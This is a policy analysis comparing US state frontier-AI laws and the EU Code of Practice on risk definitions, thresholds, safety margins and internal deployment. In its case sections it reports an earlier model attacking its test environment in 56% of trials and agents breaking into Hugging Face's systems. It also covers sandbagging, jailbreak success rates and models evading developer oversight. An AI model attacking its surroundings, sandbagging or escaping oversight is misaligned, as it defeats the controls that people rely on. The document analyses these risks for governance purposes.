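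The final chapter also invokes the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet assess completely. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked for rules based on an empirical analysis of what AI systems can do. The EU's drafters instead asked companies to manage some risks before good evidence exists, and to extrapolate from current trends when looking for such risks.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, made a simpler argument in its response to the third draft. Its director, Gaia Marcus, compared general-purpose models to engines and said it makes more sense to regulate an engine's safety than to certify every car that uses it. This supports placing duties on model developers, but a disclosure law could do that too.

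The strongest argument for prescribing a process seems to be that it makes companies do all the work, and in the right order. A company that must write scenarios, test the model and estimate the harm before it decides is less likely to overlook a risk, or to pick a release date first and then justify it. But the process cannot ensure that the company judges the risk well, and two careful companies could reach different answers from the same evidence.

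### Burden and legal uncertainty

Industry groups largely considered even the final Code too restrictive, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. One worry about such rules is that they lock in methods that will soon be out of date, and another is that people who could be improving safeguards will spend their time documenting them. The Code does require substantial paperwork. For each relevant evaluation, a Model Report must include all the results, an explanation of the method and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs.

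The chapter addresses part of this complaint. Companies need not repeat assessments that are still valid, and they can skip some of the work for a model no riskier than one already assessed. Smaller companies can give less detail in their Model Reports. A company can also use a better method if it can show that the method works.

In a joint statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters also said they had assumed that the chapter's duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise it or find other ways to limit the duties to the most advanced models. The burden seems tolerable for OpenAI or Google, but it would be much harder to justify for a company whose model passed an outdated threshold while being well behind the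 frontier.

Legal uncertainty is the more serious objection, and Meta gave it as one reason for refusing to sign. The AI Act attaches a "presumption of conformity" to harmonized technical standards, although CSET wrote that the Code's signatories gain it. The Code itself states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company could complete every step and still learn later that the AI Office did not consider its framework state-of-the-art. In *Feedback on version 3, GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson raised a related concern about the third draft, objecting that the drafters had stressed rapid updating without mentioning the stability that businesses and families need to plan.

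The Commission replies that signing still gives more certainty than the alternatives. When enforcement began in August 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, said more broadly that the AI Act itself "gives innovators legal certainty", as Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reported. On stability, the drafters had recommended reviewing the chapter on a regular schedule, such as every two years, with emergency changes only in very rare cases.

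The AI Office has also begun to settle particular questions through a taskforce of signatories that it chairs. The German article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026) reports that, at a meeting on 17 July 2026, the office said companies may use marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances and under strict conditions. These clauses let a company relax its safeguards because other companies' models already pose a similar risk. In October, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) provided a legal analysis of Commitment 8, on internal responsibility, and a detailed checklist.

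Such guidance should make compliance easier to predict, but it also partly confirms the objection, because the Commission was still publishing explanations of what companies had agreed to more than a year after they signed the Code in 2025.

### Weakened drafts and discretionary words

IAPP reported that civil society groups and safety advocates complained that the drafters had deferred too much to technology companies. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped lead the negotiations on the AI Act, agreed that providers had "obtained important concessions" and concluded that they now had no excuse for failing to follow the Code.

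The drafts show some retreat. The third draft had 16 commitments for providers of models with systemic risk and the final chapter has ten, but the drafters were also merging and simplifying the text, so the count is a poor measure of how much they retreated. Both versions include the central duty to keep systemic risks at an acceptable level. The final text is weaker on public scrutiny, and CSET criticized it for requiring companies to publish summaries of their frameworks only under limited conditions.

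Critics can also point out that the final wording still leaves room for discretion, because a signatory promises "appropriate" trigger points, risk tiers and safeguards. If the company alone decided what was appropriate, the Code would be close to California's disclosure law, except that it covered more topics.

The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary to achieve the purpose of assessing or mitigating systemic risk, so a company cannot defend a measure merely by saying that it was convenient or common. The Code adds that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state-of-the-art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. The company must also keep track of its reasons for choosing a method and provide them if the AI Office asks.

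These definitions give the AI Office grounds to challenge a weak framework, but someone still has to recognize one. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, published a sample framework based mainly on the Code, with example wording and blanks for companies to fill in. METR warned that it did not believe the sample was state-of-the-art or reduced risks to acceptable levels. A company could adopt a similar document with every section filled in, and an inexperienced official might not see its weaknesses.

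Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The drafters doubted that it had enough people to use such powers well. In a joint statement in July 2025, they called its staff exceptional but too few, and called for the AI safety unit to grow to 100 people.

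## Which harms a framework must address

A framework has to cover only the risks that fall within the legal definition. The American and European definitions differ more than the rules on what a framework must contain. The American definition relies on numerical thresholds and a short list of dangerous conduct, while the European one has no numbers and is deliberately open-ended.

### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

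California's definition, in the text that AGORA reproduces, is the same in substance as New York's, in the New York State Senate's text. A risk is catastrophic only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The risk is foreseeable and material. Neither statute defines these words, but they presumably exclude far-fetched scenarios and negligible probabilities.
- The company's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model would materially contribute to the harm. The model need not be the only cause, and the company need not have released it. Because storage is included, a company probably has to consider what thieves could do with a model it never sold.
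- More than 50 people would die or suffer serious injury, or the damage to property would exceed $1 billion. Deaths and injuries appear to count together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would be enough.
- The harm would arise from a single incident.
- In that incident, the model would (a) give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, (b) carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, or (c) evade the control of its developer or user.

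Under the statutes, a risk is catastrophic only if it involves both the required level of casualties or damage and either weapons help, unsupervised crime or evasion of control by a model. Some summaries, such as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, wrongly list these as four separate kinds of catastrophic risk. On that reading, the risk that a model would help someone make a nerve agent that injured three people would be catastrophic, even though three injuries are far below the statutory threshold.

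The statutes are slightly ambiguous. The words "arising from a single incident" come straight after the property damage, so someone could argue that they qualify only the damage, and that a risk of 51 deaths by any means would count. An official analysis of the nearly final bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), supports the opposite reading. After describing both the casualties and the damage, it states that "such harm must arise from a single incident" in which a model does one of the listed things.

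The numerical thresholds probably exclude fewer harms than they seem to. A framework deals with possible events, and a model that could help someone release a pathogen that kills 20 people could usually help with one that kills 60. A developer could therefore rarely leave out a dangerous capability by arguing that the harm would stay below the thresholds. The list of what a model must do for a harm to count excludes much more.

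### Exclusions and lost share value

Both statutes exclude risks from information that anyone could find, in substantially similar form, in a source other than a foundation model. For example, a model does not create a catastrophic risk by repeating a page from a published chemistry textbook. The committee contrasted a search engine, which might direct someone to information about deadly pathogens, with a frontier model that could synthesize that information and guide the user through making one. The exclusion therefore seems to cover a model that repeats public information, but not one that teaches a user how to apply it. A company also cannot exclude a risk merely because a competing model gives the same answer, since the public source must be something other than a foundation model.

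The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. This exclusion would cover a lawful cyber operation by a federal agency, but not one by a state agency or a foreign government.

The remaining exclusion covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. For example, criminals might use conventional malware to shut down a port and ask a model only to translate the ransom note. This exclusion adds little, because the main definition already requires a material contribution.

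Under separate provisions, neither California (section 22757.16) nor New York (section 1423) counts a fall in the value of equity as damage to property. If a cyberattack destroys $300 million of equipment and the victim's shares then lose $5 billion in value, only the $300 million counts. Without this rule, the $5 billion might have counted too, because both statutes define property to include intangible property.

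Neither statute makes clear whether lost sales count, though they can be a large part of the cost of a cyberattack. An earlier version of the California bill covered damage to "rights in money or property", according to the committee's 16 July analysis, *SB 53* (2025). The enacted version refers only to property, so a developer could argue that a factory's lost income during a shutdown does not count.

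### Systemic risk in the EU

Under Article 3(65) of the AI Act, which the Code of Practice reproduces, a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which includes the businesses that build products on the model.

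*Recital 110*, in the explanatory preamble to the EU AI Act, gives examples of harm such as major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and damage to democratic processes. The words "include, but are not limited to" leave the list open. In Holistic AI's copy, the recital ends with the risk of a chain reaction that could affect an entire city or community.

The Code turns this definition into two tasks. Under Measure 2.1, a signatory must always include the four "specified systemic risks" in Appendix 1.4:

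- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** enabling attacks or accidents, for instance by making it much easier for a malicious person to obtain a weapon.
- **Loss of control:** humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** enabling the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, by targeting large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions.

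The signatory must also search for other risks. It starts with a list based on the five types in Appendix 1.1: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must draw on the appendix's examples, which include public mental health, privacy, the environment, non-human welfare, economic security and concentration of power. The signatory then examines the nature and possible sources of each listed risk and decides which are systemic.

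Suppose a company's chatbot has tens of millions of regular users, many of them lonely teenagers. The company lists emotional dependence as a possible risk because public mental health is one of the examples. If much weaker chatbots cause the same dependence, the company could argue that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities and take it off the list. If the dependence comes from the chatbot's unusual skill at persuasion, the company would probably have to keep the risk and put it through the full assessment.

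### Four hypothetical cases

The table shows whether each regime would have required the developer's framework to address the risk of particular events. It assumes that the model is large enough to fall under all three regimes, that its developer has signed the Code, that the event was foreseeable, that the model contributed materially to it, and that all the financial losses are damage to property.

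| Event | California and New York | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| A terrorist releases a pathogen made with the model's expert-level help, and 60 people die or suffer serious injury | Yes | Yes, as a biological risk |
| The model, acting without supervision, carries out three separate cyberattacks that cost $400 million each | Probably not | Yes, as cyber offence |
| Criminals direct the model throughout a cyberattack that costs $2 billion | Probably not | Yes, as cyber offence |
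| A political group uses the model to manipulate millions of voters, and nobody dies | No | Yes, as harmful manipulation |

The pathogen is the only case that clearly gets the same result under every regime, and small changes to the facts would matter. If 15 of the 60 victims had only a mild fever, only 45 would count under the American laws, too few to meet the threshold. The result could also change if a university laboratory followed the model's advice and released the pathogen by accident, because the American wording covers help with a weapon. The Code includes accidents and has no minimum number of victims.

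The three cyberattacks cost $1.2 billion in total, but none cost more than $1 billion. The July version of California's bill would probably have let the state add the costs together, because it covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". Legislators later deleted "scheme, or course of conduct", which suggests that each attack now counts separately. However, neither statute defines a single incident. If the model had exploited one flaw in widely used software to attack all three victims on the same night, the state could argue that this was one incident costing $1.2 billion.

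The criminals' attack causes twice the required damage, but a human supervises it. The statutes don't require the supervisor to be the developer or to have good intentions, so a criminal who chooses the target and approves each step seems to provide meaningful human oversight. The July bill would have covered this case, because its list of dangerous capabilities included the ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack".

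The answer might be different if the criminals gave the model a single instruction and left it to work for a week. The state might also argue that the model was evading its developer's control because the criminals had bypassed its safeguards. That argument seems weaker, because the statutes refer to the model evading control, and here the model was obeying its user.

The political manipulation campaign involves neither the harm that both statutes require nor any of the conduct they list. But if an unsupervised model tricked people out of more than $1 billion in one incident, this could be theft by false pretence, which both statutes list. The Code covers the manipulation campaign because the campaign targets a large population, but the company could still judge the risk acceptable and release the model.

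### Whether the American definition is too narrow

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the EU covers more risks and a wider set of harms than any current state law, and that American legislators have been moving towards narrower definitions. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered damage of at least $500 million and had a general category for grave harm to public safety and security. SB 53 has no such category, but it was the first of the state bills to add loss of control, and its drafters halved the casualty threshold from 100 people to 50 during the summer of 2025.

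The best defence of the narrow definition is the idea of marginal risk. Governor Newsom's working group advised legislators to focus on risks beyond those society already accepts from older technology such as search engines. The committee argued that the listed dangers meet this test because causing them once required an expert. This is a good reason to leave out harms such as ordinary medical misinformation repeated by a chatbot.

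It's a poor reason to leave out human-directed cyberattacks. The committee itself warned that AI could lower technical barriers for attackers and that state-sponsored groups could use it against power grids. A model that lets a novice do the work of a skilled hacker adds risk even if the novice supervises every step. Political compromise may better explain the change, since the committee listed narrower definitions among the changes made to meet opponents' concerns.

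Legislators could have narrowed the July wording on cyberattacks by requiring "expert-level assistance", as they had already done for weapons. That would have addressed an objection supporters could raise, that the July wording was too broad because almost any model that writes code could "assist" in a cyberattack in some small way.

Accidents are another gap. In SB 53's findings, legislators expressed concern about catastrophic risks from malfunctions as well as malicious use. But suppose a model that manages a regional power grid misreads its data and causes a blackout that kills 60 people. The model has not helped with a weapon, evaded anyone's control or carried out a cyberattack, and a human operator who made the same mistake would probably not be guilty of murder or assault. So the risk seems to fall outside the definition. A signatory to the Code would be more likely to identify it,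 because Appendix 1.1 includes major accidents and critical infrastructure among its examples.

Omitting political manipulation is easier to defend, because it is hard to say how many changed votes would amount to a catastrophe, or to separate a model's influence from everything else voters see. A law about how companies limit political persuasion would probably also face a free-speech challenge in American courts. Still, the committee warned that AI persuasion at scale could undermine democratic institutions, and these difficulties seem a better reason for a separate law than for ignoring the problem.

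A company that causes harm outside the definition of catastrophic risk may still be liable under other laws, but it would not have had to explain in advance how it planned to prevent that harm. It could choose to cover other harms, such as manipulation, in its framework, but the state might have trouble enforcing those commitments because both statutes define a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks.

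California's Department of Technology reviews each year which models and developers the law applies to, but the state has no scheduled way to correct the definition of catastrophic risk. New York's DFS office can recommend changes to any part of the RAISE Act in its annual reports, which start in January 2028.

### Whether the European definition is too open

The opposite complaint is that a company can never be sure it has finished looking for harms. "Society as a whole" could include almost anything, and few accepted tests exist for a model's effect on non-human welfare or the concentration of power. A company might spend months on such questions when its specialists could have been testing whether the model helps people make biological weapons.

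The legal definition addresses part of this complaint. A risk that is not specific to high-impact capabilities, or cannot spread at scale, is not systemic, however serious for the people affected. If a model sometimes gives bad legal advice just as much weaker models do, the company has a good argument for leaving this out. The Code also makes the depth of the assessment proportionate to the risk. When in doubt, signatories are to read Appendix 1 in good faith, considering the probability and severity of the harm as well as the legal definition.

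These limits reduce companies' work more than their uncertainty about which risks to cover. Neither "significant impact" nor "at scale" has a numerical threshold, and two careful companies could disagree about whether emotional dependence on a chatbot qualifies. The AI Office could help by publishing guidance with examples of risks that companies may leave out. The Code already provides for signatories to read the chapter in line with the office's guidance.

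The open search is most useful for risks that the drafters did not name. For example, many copies of a model might trade electricity for different companies and learn to keep prices high without anyone telling them to. Such collusion is not one of the four specified risks, and it would probably not count as a catastrophic risk under California's or New York's law. But the Code lists collusion between AI models as a possible source of risk and economic security as something to protect, so a signatory whose model was good at trading would have reason to investigate.

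## Thresholds, mitigations and the decision to proceed

For each harm its framework covers, a company must decide how capable a model can become before the harm is a serious prospect, what safeguards such a model needs, and whether to go ahead with it. Items 2 to 4 of the American lists and Measures 4.1, 4.2 and 5.1 of the EU Code deal with these decisions. The Code forbids a company to go ahead unless it has judged the risks acceptable. The American statutes contain no such rule, although a company can bind itself to one by writing it into its framework.

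### Describing thresholds in California and New York

Under item 2, a company must describe its thresholds. It may set several tiers for each risk, but one is enough, and the thresholds don't have to be measurable. In California, a company could set its threshold at "substantial help to a novice who wants to make a biological weapon" without naming a test. New York requires a detailed description, so the company would probably have to explain there how it recognizes substantial help.

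The definition of catastrophic risk slightly limits the choice of thresholds, because its minimum of just over 50 casualties may be far below what a company considers severe. OpenAI's voluntary *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A threshold designed for harm on that scale might not flag a model that could help someone kill 60 people.

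OpenAI (2026) has since announced a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which applies parts of this approach to its legal duties and uses the statutory figures. The document is the company's frontier AI framework in California and the public summary of its Safety and Security Framework in the EU. Its highest tiers for cyberattacks and biological weapons repeat the Preparedness Framework's definitions almost word for word, so OpenAI has to rely on the tiers below them to cover smaller catastrophes.

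Items 3 and 4 cover mitigations and their review before release or extensive internal use, but they do not make the decision to proceed depend on the review's outcome. A company could find its safeguards inadequate and release the model anyway, as long as its framework did not rule this out and it did not mislead anyone about the risk. Item 4 also does not cover training, so a company could keep making a dangerous model more capable for months before it had to describe any review.

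OpenAI has promised more than this. Its Frontier Governance Framework states that if a model's remaining risks exceed acceptable levels, the company will not deploy it without further measures that "sufficiently minimize risk". Because California requires OpenAI to comply with its own framework, the promise works as a legal prohibition, but a weak one, since OpenAI decides which risks are acceptable and gives no figure. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 document, similarly objects that the sections on safeguards mostly do not state how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

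### Tiers, margins and the duty not to proceed in the EU

Measure 4.1 requires a signatory to set tiers for each systemic risk it has identified, at levels it chooses. The tiers must be measurable and describe what a model can do, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. For some risks, such as a model's effect on the concentration of power, tiers may make little sense, and the signatory can then use other criteria. Tiers are always required for the four specified risks, which include harmful manipulation.

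OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation, where it describes its approach as "exploratory". OpenAI argues that monitoring after release handles manipulation risks better than testing before it. That may well be true of influence campaigns, which are easier to see in real use than in a laboratory, but the Code makes no exception for harmful manipulation.

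The Code does not explain why a company must define at least one risk tier that its model has not yet reached. The likely reason is that without one, the company would have no agreed way to tell whether its next model was more dangerous, and no safeguards planned for it. It would also have no further tier to make forecasts about.

A tier is different from a limit on acceptable risk, because a model can reach a high tier and still pose an acceptable risk if its safeguards are good enough. The company must therefore explain how it uses tiers to judge whether risks are acceptable, and why this method keeps them acceptable. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) blurs the distinction by describing Measure 4.1 as requiring "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk".

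The company must decide whether the overall risk is acceptable, as well as each separate risk. For example, it might accept a model's hacking ability because it monitors everything the model does, or accept a model's ability to evade monitoring because the model is a poor hacker. A model that is good at both could evade the monitoring and hack undetected.

The company must also apply its criteria with a safety margin that allows for the chance that the model improves after the assessment, that testers failed to bring out its full abilities, or that users find a way around the safeguards.

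Under Measure 4.2, a signatory will "only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, or if the signatory can foresee that they soon won't be, it must deal with the problem first. It may have to withhold the model, restrict who can use it, or withdraw it from sale.

The duty covers development, so a company might have to interrupt a training run. Some development can presumably continue, because Measure 5.1 lists one kind, training a model to refuse certain requests, as a possible safeguard. The sensible reading is that the company can keep making the model safer, but not more capable.

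Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to be robust for the way the company distributes the model. This is a serious problem for a company that lets people download its model's weights, because a filter on the company's servers doesn't protect a copy running elsewhere, and someone with the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing harmful requests. A model might therefore pose an acceptable risk as an online service but not as a download.

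### A biological-risk case with numbers

A company has written a 200-question test on solving the practical problems of growing and preparing a dangerous pathogen. Experienced laboratory technicians average 60%, so the company sets its threshold there, reasoning that a model with that score could stand in for a technician. Its new model, tested with its refusals switched off, answers 110 questions correctly, or 55%.

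After the company released its previous model, outside researchers used better prompts to raise that model's score by nine points. The company therefore adopts a margin of ten points, which it adds to every score:

55% + 10 points = 65%, which is above 60%.

With the margin, the company treats the model as having reached the threshold. Without it, the model is five points short.

| | California | New York | EU Code |
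|---|---|---|---|
| The 60% threshold | The company must describe its approach | The company must describe in detail how it sets and assesses the threshold | The company must define a measurable tier, justify how it uses the tier, and have at least one tier that the model has not reached |
| The margin | Optional | Optional | Required, and appropriate to the risk |
| If the framework has no margin | The company can release the model without the safeguards for the 60% threshold | The same | The framework does not meet Measure 4.1 |
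| If the framework has a ten-point margin | The company must apply the safeguards its framework promises at 60% | The same | The company must also judge the remaining risk acceptable before it proceeds |
| What the company reports | A public summary of the assessment and its results | The same | A detailed justification for the AI Office, including the margin |

In California and New York, the ten-point margin has legal force only because the company wrote it into its framework. A rival whose framework had no margin could release the same model, with the same score, without any biological safeguards. It would have to summarize the assessment in its transparency report, where it could truthfully say that the model scored below the threshold. But claiming that the model could not help anyone make a weapon might be a misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

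The Code requires a margin but does not set its size or require it to be expressed in points. The company could instead use stronger safeguards than a model scoring 55% seems to need. It could also choose a four-point margin, which would bring the score only to 59%, but it would struggle to persuade the AI Office that four points was appropriate when its previous model had gained nine.

After applying the margin, the company must still determine whether the risk is acceptable before it can release the model in the EU. The company adds a filter, and testers who try to trick the model get dangerous help in 12 of 100 attempts. If the company's criteria allow no more than two, it must hold the release, improve the filter and repeat the assessment. Once the risk is acceptable, the Model Report must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which the company's reasoning would fail, which might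 include a new prompting method that raises the score by more than ten points.

It is unclear whether this model has "reached" the 60% tier. By its score alone it hasn't, so 60% could serve as the tier not yet reached. But a company that already treats its model as being in that tier gets no further warning from it. Defining a higher tier as well would be safer, perhaps for a model that can help an expert design a new pathogen.

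### GPT-6 Astra and the end of OpenAI's scale

This became a practical problem in 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that, given the model's strong early test results, it could not rule out "Critical" cybersecurity capability, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the designation on 1 September, making Astra the company's first model to reach that level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release two days later.

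A model is Critical if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Tier 3, the highest cyber tier in the Frontier Governance Framework published in May 2026, has the same two conditions, so Astra has reached it.

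Based on that text, OpenAI's cyber tiers do not satisfy the Code for Astra. Cyber offence is one of the four specified risks, so OpenAI cannot substitute other criteria for tiers. However, the published document only summarises the framework that the AI Office receives, and the full version may contain a higher tier.

OpenAI could probably fix the published version easily. It explained the designation mainly by Astra's ability to find and exploit flaws. If Astra cannot yet plan and complete new kinds of attack alone, OpenAI could make that ability a separate Tier 4. If it can, OpenAI would need to describe something more dangerous. California and New York require neither change, because they allow a framework to end at a level that the developer's models have already passed.

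The same release is a test case for the duty not to proceed. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of a model with Critical cyber capability until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it judged Astra by its April 2025 definitions.

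Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development and pause internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI said it had paused certain training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July. It then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. Larger training runs for future versions of Astra stayed on hold for longer, and OpenAI restarted the biggest on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place.

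This was a partial halt. Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on when it specified its Critical standard, because the promise applied only until then. California would probably struggle to enforce the promise anyway, since OpenAI made it in the voluntary framework and left it out of the Frontier Governance Framework. The state could point out that OpenAI says the two documents "together" set out its practices, but OpenAI names only the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53. The question would be simpler in the EU, because Measure 4.2 applies to development regardless of what a company has promised elsewhere.

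OpenAI did judge the risks of release acceptable, or in its own terms "sufficiently" minimized. Some of its evidence concerned people who might misuse the model. In tests with jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model past its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is

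1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 0.59, or nearly 60%.

Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker would face other obstacles. OpenAI also uses automated filters and watches accounts for signs of misuse. It initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that these protections might sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

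OpenAI also built tests to see what Astra might do without a malicious user. The tests tempted a model to attack the surrounding computer systems instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. OpenAI also added monitoring that can stop unauthorized actions.

Measure 5.1 calls for this kind of evidence, but the Code does not specify what refusal rate would count as robust. OpenAI would have to persuade the AI Office that its safeguards, in combination, were good enough.

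### Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds

Anthropic's recent models have not reached the highest threshold on its scale for chemical and biological weapons. Its CB-1 threshold concerns help with known weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with novel ones. According to gentic.news, the company concluded in 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had met CB-1 but not CB-2. The Code's rule is easy to satisfy for such a model because it has not yet met CB-2. If a later model crossed CB-2, Anthropic would need a further tier, as OpenAI does for Astra.

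CB-2 can serve as the unreached tier only if it or something equivalent appears in the framework that Anthropic gives the AI Office, because the EU rule applies to that document. CB-1 and CB-2 come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company calls voluntary. For SB 53, Anthropic has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework with its own tiered system.

The wording of CB-2 has also changed. An earlier version covered models that could assist moderately resourced teams with expert backing. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a tracker of companies' terms and policies, describes a newer version that covers models that could functionally replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification. The newer test looks harder to meet, since a model could give a team substantial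 help without replacing the best specialist in the world. A company can therefore change which models fall below a threshold by rewording it.

gentic.news argues that a final threshold of this kind creates a bias towards finding that a model has not crossed it. Evidence about novel weapons is rarely conclusive, and if a company needs strong evidence before it declares a threshold crossed, doubtful cases will end up as "not crossed". The article proposes intermediate warning levels, at which uncertainty would count in favour of caution.

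Both companies have sometimes acted cautiously without such levels. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 protections for both thresholds even though it concluded that the model had met only one, and OpenAI began slowing Astra before it had confirmed the Critical designation. But a company that decides case by case can decide differently next time. Google DeepMind's announcement (2025, extended April 2026) describes new "tracked capability levels" in some areas, in addition to the critical levels already in its framework. These may work as the kind of warning that gentic.news describes.

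### How reliably developers can measure a threshold

All of these rules depend on someone being able to tell where a model stands. Chance alone can blur the answer. In the biological-risk case, if the 200 questions are a random sample of all the questions the company might have asked, the standard error of the model's score is

√(0.55 × 0.45 / 200) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 points.

The 95% confidence interval then runs from about 48% to 62%, so the true score could still be 60%. With 1,000 questions, the interval would narrow to between 52% and 58%, and the company could be fairly confident that the model was below the threshold on this test.

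Adding questions to a test would not help if the testers had failed to bring out what the model can do. Better prompts or software tools can raise a score long after release, so OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities. Its Preparedness Framework also covers sandbagging, in which a model does worse in a test than it would in real use. The framework calls for either finding a way of testing that overcomes this or assuming a cautious upper bound for the score.

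Tests can also become too easy. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score establishes only a minimum level of capability, and OpenAI was also concerned that the results might be contaminated. It therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Each flaw is worth five percentage points, which is too coarse for fine distinctions near a threshold. OpenAI's designation also rested on experts' work with the model, in which Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into a working attack.

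Some developers save work by comparing a new model with one they have already assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relies partly on the finding that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance the capability frontier. The Code allows this within limits, and repeating every test on a weaker model would achieve little. But any mistake in assessing the earlier model carries over to the later ones.

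In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the protections Anthropic had chosen for that model, but thought the company's process for making such decisions was "breaking down" and might not give the right answer for Opus 5. Anthropic reported greater uncertainty about one of its risk ratings after disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

Such uncertainty is unlikely to disappear soon, so a good framework needs a rule for inconclusive test results. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework states that the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, but does not commit the company to doing so again. The Code requires signatories to account for such doubts in their safety margins. California and New York do not require a framework to say how inconclusive results will be handled.

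## Internal use, model-weight security and incidents

Developers usually start using a new model internally well before they decide whether to release it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, and that Anthropic's staff used several versions of Claude Opus 4.6 while the company was still training the model. A company might also use a model internally and never release it.

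A model can do harm before its release. Thieves could steal its weights and remove its safeguards. Testers often switch off a model's refusals to measure what it can do, so the version inside the company may be more dangerous than the one customers eventually get. Staff may also give the model access to the company's own code and computers and ask it to help build its successor. Pistillo describes a common worry that if models do more and more of the work of designing new models, progress could accelerate until people can no longer understand or control the result. A rule that applied only at release would come too late to prevent these harms.

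### Internal use in California and New York

In both states, item 4 of the framework covers the review a developer carries out when it decides to use a model "extensively internally". Neither statute defines "extensively". Daily use across a whole company probably qualifies, while a week's trial by twenty researchers probably doesn't. But the number of users is a poor measure of risk. A small team that leaves thousands of copies writing training code unattended may be taking a bigger risk than 3,000 employees who use the same model to draft emails. New York requires a detailed description, so a developer there would probably have to explain what it counts as extensive use.

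Item 10 covers how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from any internal use, extensive or not. This includes the risk that a model circumvents the developer's oversight. For example, a framework might state that the developer logs every command its coding agents run and requires a person to approve any change to the monitoring software.

It is less clear whether a model under test is in "internal use". The state could argue that it is, because testing happens inside the company. The developer could answer that testing is part of "development", which the definition of catastrophic risk lists separately from "use".

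The framework matters more for internal models because a developer may never have to publish the other public document, the transparency report, for them. A developer owes that report only when it makes a model available to others, and giving outsiders access mainly so that they can evaluate the model does not count.

Every three months, a large frontier developer must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Under the California text in AGORA, the developer can specify "another reasonable schedule" and communicate it in writing to the Office of Emergency Services (OES). If a company chose to report once a year, OES could object that this was unreasonable, but the statute gives it no power to approve or reject the schedule. In New York, the company has to request a different schedule and the DFS office has to agree to it.

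The words "any assessment" leave a gap. If a company starts using a powerful model in January but does not assess the risk until June, it arguably has nothing to summarize in April. The state would then have to look at the company's framework. If the company promised there to assess a model before using it extensively, it has broken that promise.

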